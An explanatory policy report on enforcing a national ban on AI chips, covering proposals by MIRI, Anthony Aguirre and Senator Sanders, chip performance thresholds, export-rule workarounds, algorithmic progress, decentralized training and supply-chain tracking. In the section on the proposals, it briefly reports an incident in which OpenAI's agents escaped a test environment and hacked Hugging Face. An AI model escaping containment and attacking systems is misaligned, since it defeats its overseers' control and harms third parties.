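# Enforcing a National Ban on High-Performance AI Chips

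## What is a national ban on AI chips, and who is proposing one?

A national ban on AI chips is a law restricting who in a country may buy, own or run the specialised processors that advanced artificial intelligence depends on. The term covers measures ranging from a halt on new sales to the compulsory surrender of chips already in use. Most people who favour such measures want to stop or slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. No government appears to have banned the chips outright, and no known bill in the US Congress would do so. The closest proposals would either cap how many chips an owner may keep outside supervised sites or regulate AI systems without restricting the hardware.

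### What the chips do

A modern AI system is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes a process that adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the network's score on some task, so developers do not write them by hand.

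Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on huge tables of numbers, and most of the steps can be done in parallel. An ordinary processor runs a few streams of instructions quickly, while an AI accelerator, or AI chip, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Examples include Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip related to graphics cards, and Google's TPU.

Training sets a model's weights. Inference runs the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer users' requests. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. The same chip can usually do either job, so a rule about chips restricts both unless someone checks what the chips are doing.

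Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computing a training run used; operations per second measure how fast a chip works. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and analysts use that speed as a unit, the H100-equivalent, to add up chips of different makes. (The unit ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips, which also affect what a chip is good for.)

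A bill now before Congress uses a training run of 10^25 FLOP as its threshold. A single H100 at full speed would need about 320 years to complete that run. Ten thousand H100s would need a little over three weeks at half their top speed, a more realistic rate because real runs lose time moving data. The chips would have to form a cluster, a set of chips that share a building or a network and can work on one task, because they must exchange partial results throughout the run.

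### Four measures, from mild to severe

Consider a university laboratory that owns 24 H100s.

Under a ban on sale or import, Nvidia and its distributors could no longer supply covered chips to domestic buyers. The laboratory would keep its 24 chips and could use them freely, but could not add to or replace them. The national stock would shrink only as chips failed or became obsolete. Meanwhile, the companies with the largest clusters would keep them and face no new rivals.

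A licence and register would require the laboratory to tell an authority what covered chips it holds and where, and to get permission to buy, sell or operate them. Anyone with a licence could still lawfully own them. Drafters would have to decide how large a holding must be before its owner has to enrol. One possible test comes from a bill in the 2023 to 2025 U.S. Congress, which defined a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations. If that means operations per second, it equals roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a register using this threshold would cover a few giant sites but not the laboratory. A register could also cover companies that rent out computing over the internet, which the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) defined.

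A cluster cap would make it illegal to keep more than a set total of computing capacity outside a monitored facility. The clearest example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. The laboratory would have to give up the eight chips it has over that limit or move its cluster into a facility where inspectors could see it.

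A possession ban would make it an offence to own even one covered chip, so the laboratory would have to surrender all 24. None of the proposals below goes that far.

Governments can combine these measures, and to some extent they must. To enforce a cluster cap of 16, for example, the authorities need something like a register to find out who has more than 16.

Several existing policies resemble a chip ban but work differently. Export controls, for example, apply to sales abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, restricts which foreign buyers may obtain advanced chips but does not limit how many a company in Texas may buy.

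Limits on training runs govern how chips are used. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, for instance, would have the Department of Energy test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers who failed to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. Someone who owned a vast number of accelerators but never trained such a system would not be fined under that rule.

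A moratorium on data centres stops construction. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a bill that would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passes an AI safety law. The findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) open with warnings from AI executives about catastrophe and lost jobs. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips, but existing data centres could keep using the chips they have. Local voters have also restricted data centres, but for other reasons. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 elections, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed, and finds that voters were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain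 on infrastructure.

### Why hardware, and why not

Advocates choose hardware because it is the ingredient of advanced AI that a government can most easily count. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone who has a copy of an algorithm or a set of trained weights can make another. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a holding far above the cap is likely to belong to an organisation with premises and a large electricity bill. Aguirre stresses that only a handful of companies make the chips, so a state could enforce limits through those companies, partly with security features inside the chip like those in modern phones. Inspectors can also count chips before anyone has built a dangerous system, whereas a law against superintelligence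 requires someone to judge what a system can do, possibly after it exists.

Critics argue that restricting chips is a poor way to target dangerous AI. The accelerators that could train a superintelligence also run medical software, weather models and office assistants, so a rule on hardware burdens many harmless users to reach a few developers. Such a rule also becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they expect models trained at their own proposed limit to become more capable, potentially much more so. They therefore add restrictions on research into AI algorithms, which a critic can fairly take as an admission that controlling chips would not be enough. Other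 opponents also reject the goal of restricting AI development. The Trump administration sees AI as a race against China, and on that view a country that restricts its own computing gives up its lead and forgoes real benefits. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes a social-media user who claimed to have terminal lung cancer and asked a congresswoman to drop her call for a pause because AI-powered medical research could save his life.

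### The proposals

MIRI's November 2025 draft is the most detailed plan to restrict the chips themselves, but it is a treaty rather than a national law. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt works only if it covers all countries, and they envision a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member would still have to impose the rules on its own companies and citizens, for whom the result would look much like a national chip ban.

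The draft limits both training and hardware. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The draft also imposes the cap of 16 H100-equivalents on hardware outside monitored facilities, while smaller holdings stay legal. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the facilities, and their first task would be to determine whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of that work and allow a wider range of uses with fewer inspections.

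Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course would. They believe it would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but they say the political will to do so does not exist.

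Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would regulate how people use computing but leave them free to own it. He wants standard measurement and reporting of the total computing used to train and run models, technical means to certify the figures, and hard caps on both training and operation. The cap on operation, which is unusual, is meant to stop a system from running too fast for people to control, a danger that a limit on training alone would not address. These duties would fall on the hardware's custodians as well as on developers, because whoever runs a cluster is best placed to record what it computes. For the laboratory with 24 chips, Aguirre's scheme would be closest to a licence and register, with a ceiling on use. He would also hold developers strictly liable for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

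The proposal that has advanced furthest politically, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his announcement cited the attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

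The bill has two main prohibitions. One is a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence, which the sponsors redefined over time. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the release from the bill's introduction, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system has to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. The change appears to narrow the definition, which matters because someone would have to apply it to real models before anyone could be sent to prison.

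The other prohibition is a pause on "advanced" AI, defined by a computing threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, takes the threshold of 10^25 operations from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the same figure for the House bill and adds that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year. Until that department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Afterwards, Stan reports, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The threshold is ten times MIRI's upper limit, so the MIRI draft would prohibit a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, but the bill's pause would not cover it.

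Nothing in the sponsors' summaries or in press accounts of the bill suggests that it limits who may buy or own chips. The only hardware measure in the summaries is export controls, meant to prevent superintelligence abroad. By these accounts, a company with 100,000 accelerators could keep them all and continue running the models it had already released. But Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that violators could forfeit assets associated with an offence, which would presumably include a cluster used for an illegal training run. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a term that Sanders and Casar liken to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

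According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the party's agenda. The House bill is still in the Oversight and Government Reform Committee, and the Senate bill is still in the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The bills would then need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to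 override his veto. The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models.

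## Which chips would be covered, and how long would the limit hold?

A law restricting AI chips would have to define them, and no clear boundary separates an AI chip from any other fast processor. Scher and colleagues admit this in the notes to MIRI's draft treaty, which leaves the precise definition to an unwritten annex. Drafters could define the chips by speed, speed relative to size, memory or intended use. They could also count the total computing capacity an owner keeps in one place, rather than judging each chip separately.

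### Tests for a single chip

US export rules measure speed as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it twice. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. MacTOPS excludes any gain from sparsity, which lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation and can double its advertised speed.

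An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The TPP is nearly the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast but each operation counts for half as much.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that went on sale in January 2025, has an advertised speed of 3,352 trillion operations a second. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes sparsity. Without sparsity it falls to 1,676 trillion, and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 6,704, about 42% of an H100's. (The advertised figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so it needs no further doubling.)

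The main threshold in the October 2023 export rules is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A domestic ban that copied it would cover at least one gaming graphics card. A threshold of 15,000 would exempt that card, but three of the cards together have a higher TPP than an H100. Gaming cards also get faster with each generation, so a fixed threshold would cover more home computers over time unless someone kept raising it.

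Speed per area, which the export rules call performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. An H100 scores about 19. The measure stops a maker from escaping a speed limit by selling the same design in smaller pieces, because half a chip has half the speed and half the area, so the ratio is unchanged. A limit on speed per area alone would cover many small modern processors, so the export rules combine it with a minimum TPP.

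A memory test can measure capacity, which determines how large a model fits on the chip, or bandwidth, which determines how quickly the chip can read the model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now uses bandwidth alongside speed. It reviews applications to sell chips to China case by case if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An American tariff introduced the same week uses narrower ranges. According to a legal summary from Mondaq (2026), the 25% charge applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, or to those in a second, still narrower band. An H100 has the right TPP for the first band but too little bandwidth, so the tariff doesn't apply to it. Bands like these work for taxing products already on the market but would make a poor ban, because the next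 chip could fall outside them.

The tariff also includes a test of intended use. Mondaq lists exemptions for chips bound for US data centres, start-ups, public bodies and consumer applications outside data centres. The 2023 export rules similarly exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres. Such a test protects gamers and laboratories, but a chip's marketing does not determine what it can do. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that in 2026 the company Pluralis Research trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters (another word for weights) mostly on consumer graphics cards.

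MIRI's draft avoids most of these problems by counting total capacity. The cap is the combined TPP of sixteen H100s, 253,184, and an owner may reach it with any mixture of chips. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s would fit under the cap and 38 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues' examples of covered clusters are three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a group of 32 recent Google TPUs, and every supercomputer. A drawback of covering every supercomputer is that a machine that only models the weather would need monitoring too, because it could run AI.

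### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

Since 2022 the United States has revised its export thresholds several times, and Nvidia has repeatedly produced chips that fall just under them.

The October 2022 rules set thresholds for both a chip's speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model. The law firm ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists limits on the same two properties for a lower tier of lightly controlled chips: 8 trillion operations and 150 gigabytes a second. The strictest controls applied only to chips that reached both a speed equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, met both conditions. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the A100's TPP but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, which kept the H100's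 TPP with the same reduction in transfer rate.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those criteria. It dropped the transfer rate, so that speed alone could bring a chip under control, and added performance density. The new criteria covered the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, which had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia disabled some of the card's computing units and sold it in China as the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

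Nvidia offered the H20 for data centres, and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) says it was designed to comply with the Biden administration's limits. By its published specifications, the H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the rule's lower tier began. Its performance density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips of its speed. The H20 therefore has only 15% of an H100's speed. But the rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350.

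The next two changes had more to do with politics than with engineering. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the Commerce Department required licences for the H20 even though the chip met the published limits. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion. According to Brookings, Nvidia said by July that the government had promised to grant the licences. The January 2026 rule went further and made Nvidia's H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP, eligible for case-by-case review. The rule also limited quantity. Mondaq reports that exporters must certify that the total TPP they ship to China is less than half of what they ship to American customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips.

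These redesigns were lawful, unlike smuggling. In each one, Nvidia reduced whatever the rule measured and kept the rest, so the rule's effect depended on whether it measured the right thing. The 2022 test largely failed, because the A800 and H800 were still excellent for training. The 2023 test partly worked. The H20 was much weaker for training, although it was still good for running finished models. Nvidia would have even more reason to redesign its chips under a domestic ban, because its home market is larger than the Chinese one. A cap on total capacity holds up better than a per-chip test, because even slow chips add to the total. Owners would instead have a reason to dispute what counts as one cluster.

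One commenter on the 2022 rules told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of specialists could understand them. The agency disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway. Exporters can hire those specialists, but a domestic rule would also apply to universities and hobbyists. Other commenters wanted more notice, and the agency replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Announcing a domestic limit in advance would also give buyers time to stockpile.

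### Why MIRI's limit is 16

The cap of 16 H100-equivalents follows from the two training limits described earlier, which require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and achieve half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so 16 of them at half speed perform about 1.58 × 10^16. The owner of an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore reach the approval threshold in 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach the prohibition threshold. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double.

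A prohibited training run would take less time under a higher cap, but a lower cap would burden more people and be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The cap of 16 is in that last range, and they add that it might have to fall to eight.

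A cluster also exceeds the cap, whatever its speed, if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Training requires memory for each weight and several numbers associated with it, so the memory limit restricts the size of the model that one site can train by itself. Its main purpose is to prevent illegal training spread over several small sites.

Under the networking criterion, chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if their machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owners have connected them to work on the same task. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits a second, so an ordinary home or office would not exceed that rate by accident.

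The cap makes large new training runs impractical, but it is weaker against changes to models that already exist. The draft prohibits further training of such models above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. Scher and colleagues chose this lower figure because the weights of many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them. But by their own assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so the government would have to rely on detection and punishment to enforce this limit.

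### How fast better methods erode the limit

The cap is set in operations, but its supporters care about capability, and a given level of capability takes fewer operations as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of this algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the cap's weaknesses.

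The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to match what 10^24 FLOP could achieve when the cap began. The middle row uses a rate between Barnett's extremes.

| Rate of progress | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2 years | 244 days | 81 days |
| 10 times a year | 2 years | 73 days | 7 days |
| 60 times a year | 2 years | 12 days | 5 hours |

The limit would stay meaningful for a year or two at the lowest estimated rate, but would be nearly useless within a year at the highest.

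The low end has the most support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency doubled every eight months, or improved 2.83 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and gets a similar figure, about 3.5 times a year. It starts from measurements by METR, a research organisation, of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates how much more computing would have been needed to produce the observed growth in task length if methods had not improved, subtracts the actual growth in computing, and attributes the remainder to algorithmic progress. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes improvements made after a model's initial training. But the result depends heavily on how computing affects task length when methods stay fixed, which the paper estimates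 from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and it advises caution for that reason.

Higher estimates come from comparing individual models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for new models that match the capability of older ones with less computing used in training. It finds that the computing needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but calls this method quite unreliable because there are few data points and small gaps in time can produce absurd rates. If a model needs a fifth of the computing of one released a month before, the implied annual rate is 5^12, or about 244 million. A small model that learned from a larger model's answers also looks very efficient, because the comparison leaves out the computing that went into the larger one. The sensible planning figure is probably nearer 3 than 60, although a government that took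 the risk of extinction seriously might not want to rely on that.

All these estimates cover years when computing grew rapidly, and progress might be slower under a ban. The best evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes save more computing the larger the training run. The computing used to train notable models was growing about 4.1 times a year, so much of the apparently steady invention may have been the growing benefit of the same two ideas as runs got larger. If that is right, researchers confined to 16 chips would see much slower progress. But the result depends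 on extrapolation from smaller experiments and covers only the initial stage of training, so it may not apply to the newer methods that improve models afterwards.

MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient training methods, training outside monitored sites, and more efficient chips, so it does not rely on progress slowing by itself. Better algorithms are a substitute for chips, as other refrigerants were for CFCs, but here the regulator would want to prevent the substitution. Barnett thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some such restrictions, however much they burden researchers' liberty. He thinks it helps that relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, but points out that restricting human researchers would do much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

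The government cannot withdraw a better method once someone publishes it, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The government could then respond only by lowering the cap, which would force inspectors to look for ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

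### Training across separated machines

A cluster cap also depends on large training runs needing many chips close together. They did need this for most of the past decade, because chips had to exchange huge amounts of data after every step. Newer methods let groups of chips work independently for longer and send each other much less data, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough to link them.

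*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between training by a large company that links several of its own data centres and training by many volunteers who pool small machines over the internet. Volunteer networks are the greater threat to a cap, because corporate sites remain large and visible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run across a dozen sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total, which would be hard for inspectors to miss, and predicts that companies will enlarge individual sites before they try it.

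The table lists the main volunteer and pooled training runs, with an older one for comparison. The compute figures use a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per training token (a word or piece of a word).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved groups, up to 112 H100s |
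| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved groups |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Open to anyone with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these models trained on separated machines. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compared it with Llama-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Llama-2-70B scored 65.6%, though Llama-2-70B did better on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues warn that the models differ in their data and training methods. Even so, separated machines can evidently produce a model as good as a conventional one from about three years earlier. Size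 alone doesn't guarantee a good score, however. The version of Consilience in the same comparison scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions.

The Pluralis run was much smaller but used more ordinary equipment. It lasted 40 days, during which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues put its efficiency at 63% of a conventional H100 system's. Their figures imply that the whole network had roughly the capacity of 40 H100s.

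Given time, a cluster that is lawful under MIRI's cap could do either run. On the assumptions above, sixteen H100s would finish the Pluralis computation in about 19 days and the Covenant computation in a little over 11 months. Covenant-72B used about half the computing that MIRI would prohibit and 5% of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. So far, pooling has saved time and let people without large clusters take part, but it has not produced a run on the scale the proposals would forbid.

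Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the computing used in decentralized training projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with recent growth of about 5-fold a year for the largest conventional runs. In December 2025, the decentralized projects still used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at a much larger scale, and that assembling enough chips would be harder. Its comparisons suggest that the networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but it does not expect them to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

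Under a ban, however, the leading companies would have stopped, so the relevant comparison would be with the legal threshold. Epoch AI says that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins for medical research, could deliver 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. That is 20 times MIRI's limit and twice the bill's. People lent their computers to Folding@home because it was legal and worthwhile, and fewer would presumably join a project that could send them to prison. An illegal project would also have to recruit without attracting attention. But those obstacles are social, and a cap on cluster size would not create them.

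MIRI's definition would make such a run unlawful, because chips connected to work on one task count as one cluster however far apart they are. But the run would be hard to find, because the chips would not be in one large building with an enormous electricity bill, and each participant might resemble any other lawful owner of a few chips. The memory limit helps in some cases. Eight B200s have the speed of about 18 H100s and more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so each participant in the Covenant run would have exceeded both the speed and memory limits. The memory limit helps less with a run like the one at Pluralis, in which each machine held only part of the model.

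Barnett considers several responses, including a stricter memory limit, a lower cap on clusters, and work by intelligence agencies. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, although he concedes that competent adversaries might evade detection. Most of these measures would make the system more intrusive. The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach. He argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing, so a state could govern it only with total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position and warns that large training runs could become less physically visible within a decade. Mueller's conclusion is too strong for now, because the largest pooled run is still comparable to a 2023 model, but it would become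 much harder to rebut if pooled runs grew another twentyfold.

### Why a finished model needs fewer chips

Even a cap that prevented all dangerous training would do little about existing dangerous models. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

Running a model takes far less computation than training it. A model like Covenant-72B needs about two operations per parameter to generate each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. Training it took about three billion times as much, and developers want training finished in weeks or months. When one person uses the model, the chips only have to keep up with the conversation. A person can therefore run one copy without a large data centre, though serving millions of people still requires one.

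Running a single copy of a model depends more on the chips' memory than on their computing speed, because they must hold all the weights and read many of them for every token. This is why the H20, which is slow by TPP but reads its memory quickly, was still valuable to Chinese buyers. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities. The draft accepts this because Scher and colleagues do not consider existing models dangerous enough to forbid.

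If a catastrophically dangerous model did appear, ordering its developer to delete it would not solve the problem. Barnett doubts that anyone could prove to other countries that every copy of the weights was gone, so he thinks it would be far easier to prevent the training than to contain the result. Some of the newest systems complicate this because they become more capable when they run for longer. If a model needed a great deal of running time to become dangerous, only large, monitored clusters might be able to supply it. If it did not, inspectors would have to track clusters of a few chips, well below the size at which Scher and colleagues expect clusters to become difficult to find.

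## How would a government find the chips and keep track of them?

A government can track new chips much more easily than chips customers already own. According to Barnett, this is because a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, while the existing stock is already spread among its buyers. A national register would have to cover both, because registering only new sales would miss existing clusters.

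### Counting new chips

A government could start by counting lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes machines using it. The number of these machines in a factory indicates how much advanced silicon it could produce, but not how many AI chips it makes, because the same machines also print processors for phones.

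TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the processors that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five designers listed. Google shipped 976,000 (about 22%), AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000 (about 5% each), and Huawei of China 132,000 (about 3%). On those figures, TSMC made the silicon for roughly 97% of the new capacity.

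An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make almost all of it. SK Hynix alone had more than half the market in 2025. This memory goes mainly into AI chips, so deliveries of it limit how many accelerators anyone can finish.

In the next step, packaging, a factory joins the processor and the memory on a common base. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on research by Epoch AI. Packaging is probably the best single place to count chips, because each finished accelerator passes through it once. But both this count and the memory count would miss gaming cards such as the RTX 5090, which uses ordinary graphics memory and simpler packaging. Together, 38 RTX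 5090s exceed MIRI's cap.

More companies handle the chips after packaging, and no server maker dominates its market the way ASML and TSMC dominate theirs. Scher and colleagues list Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo among the companies whose records an authority would need, because they build the chips into servers and sell the servers.

An American regulator would have no direct authority over most of these companies, but it could demand sales records from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which are all American, and count chips at the border. Epoch AI's research is evidence that counting at the border can work. Relying mainly on customs records, its analysts estimated that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026. If outsiders can produce an estimate like this, a customs service with access to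 every declaration should do better. A register must also record each chip's model, because chips differ in performance. According to the same research, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing performance, partly because it relies more on weaker chips.

Sales records would also account for many of the chips quickly. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI notes in its methodology. But the first buyer may not be the final owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a company that assembles servers. Installation can then take weeks or months. A register would therefore need a report at every step as each chip moves from the designer to the assembler to the building where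 it ends up.

Chip design and manufacturing may not stay this concentrated. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article excerpted in the newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Huawei claims to have found ways to make nearly state-of-the-art silicon without the most advanced machinery. People familiar with its plans told the newspaper that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. They also said Chinese manufacturers aimed to raise production of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Those are targets, and Nvidia's best chip still has around four times the computing power of Huawei's. If China met them, though, an American register could no longer rely on the records of four American designers and one Taiwanese manufacturer, and customs officers would have to catch chips with no American paperwork. Barnett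 thinks a way of making AI chips without today's enormous factories is unlikely to emerge soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### How many chips exist, and who has them

Nobody has an official count of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the stock from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Its total in January 2026 was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would need over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By May the total was around 20 million, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

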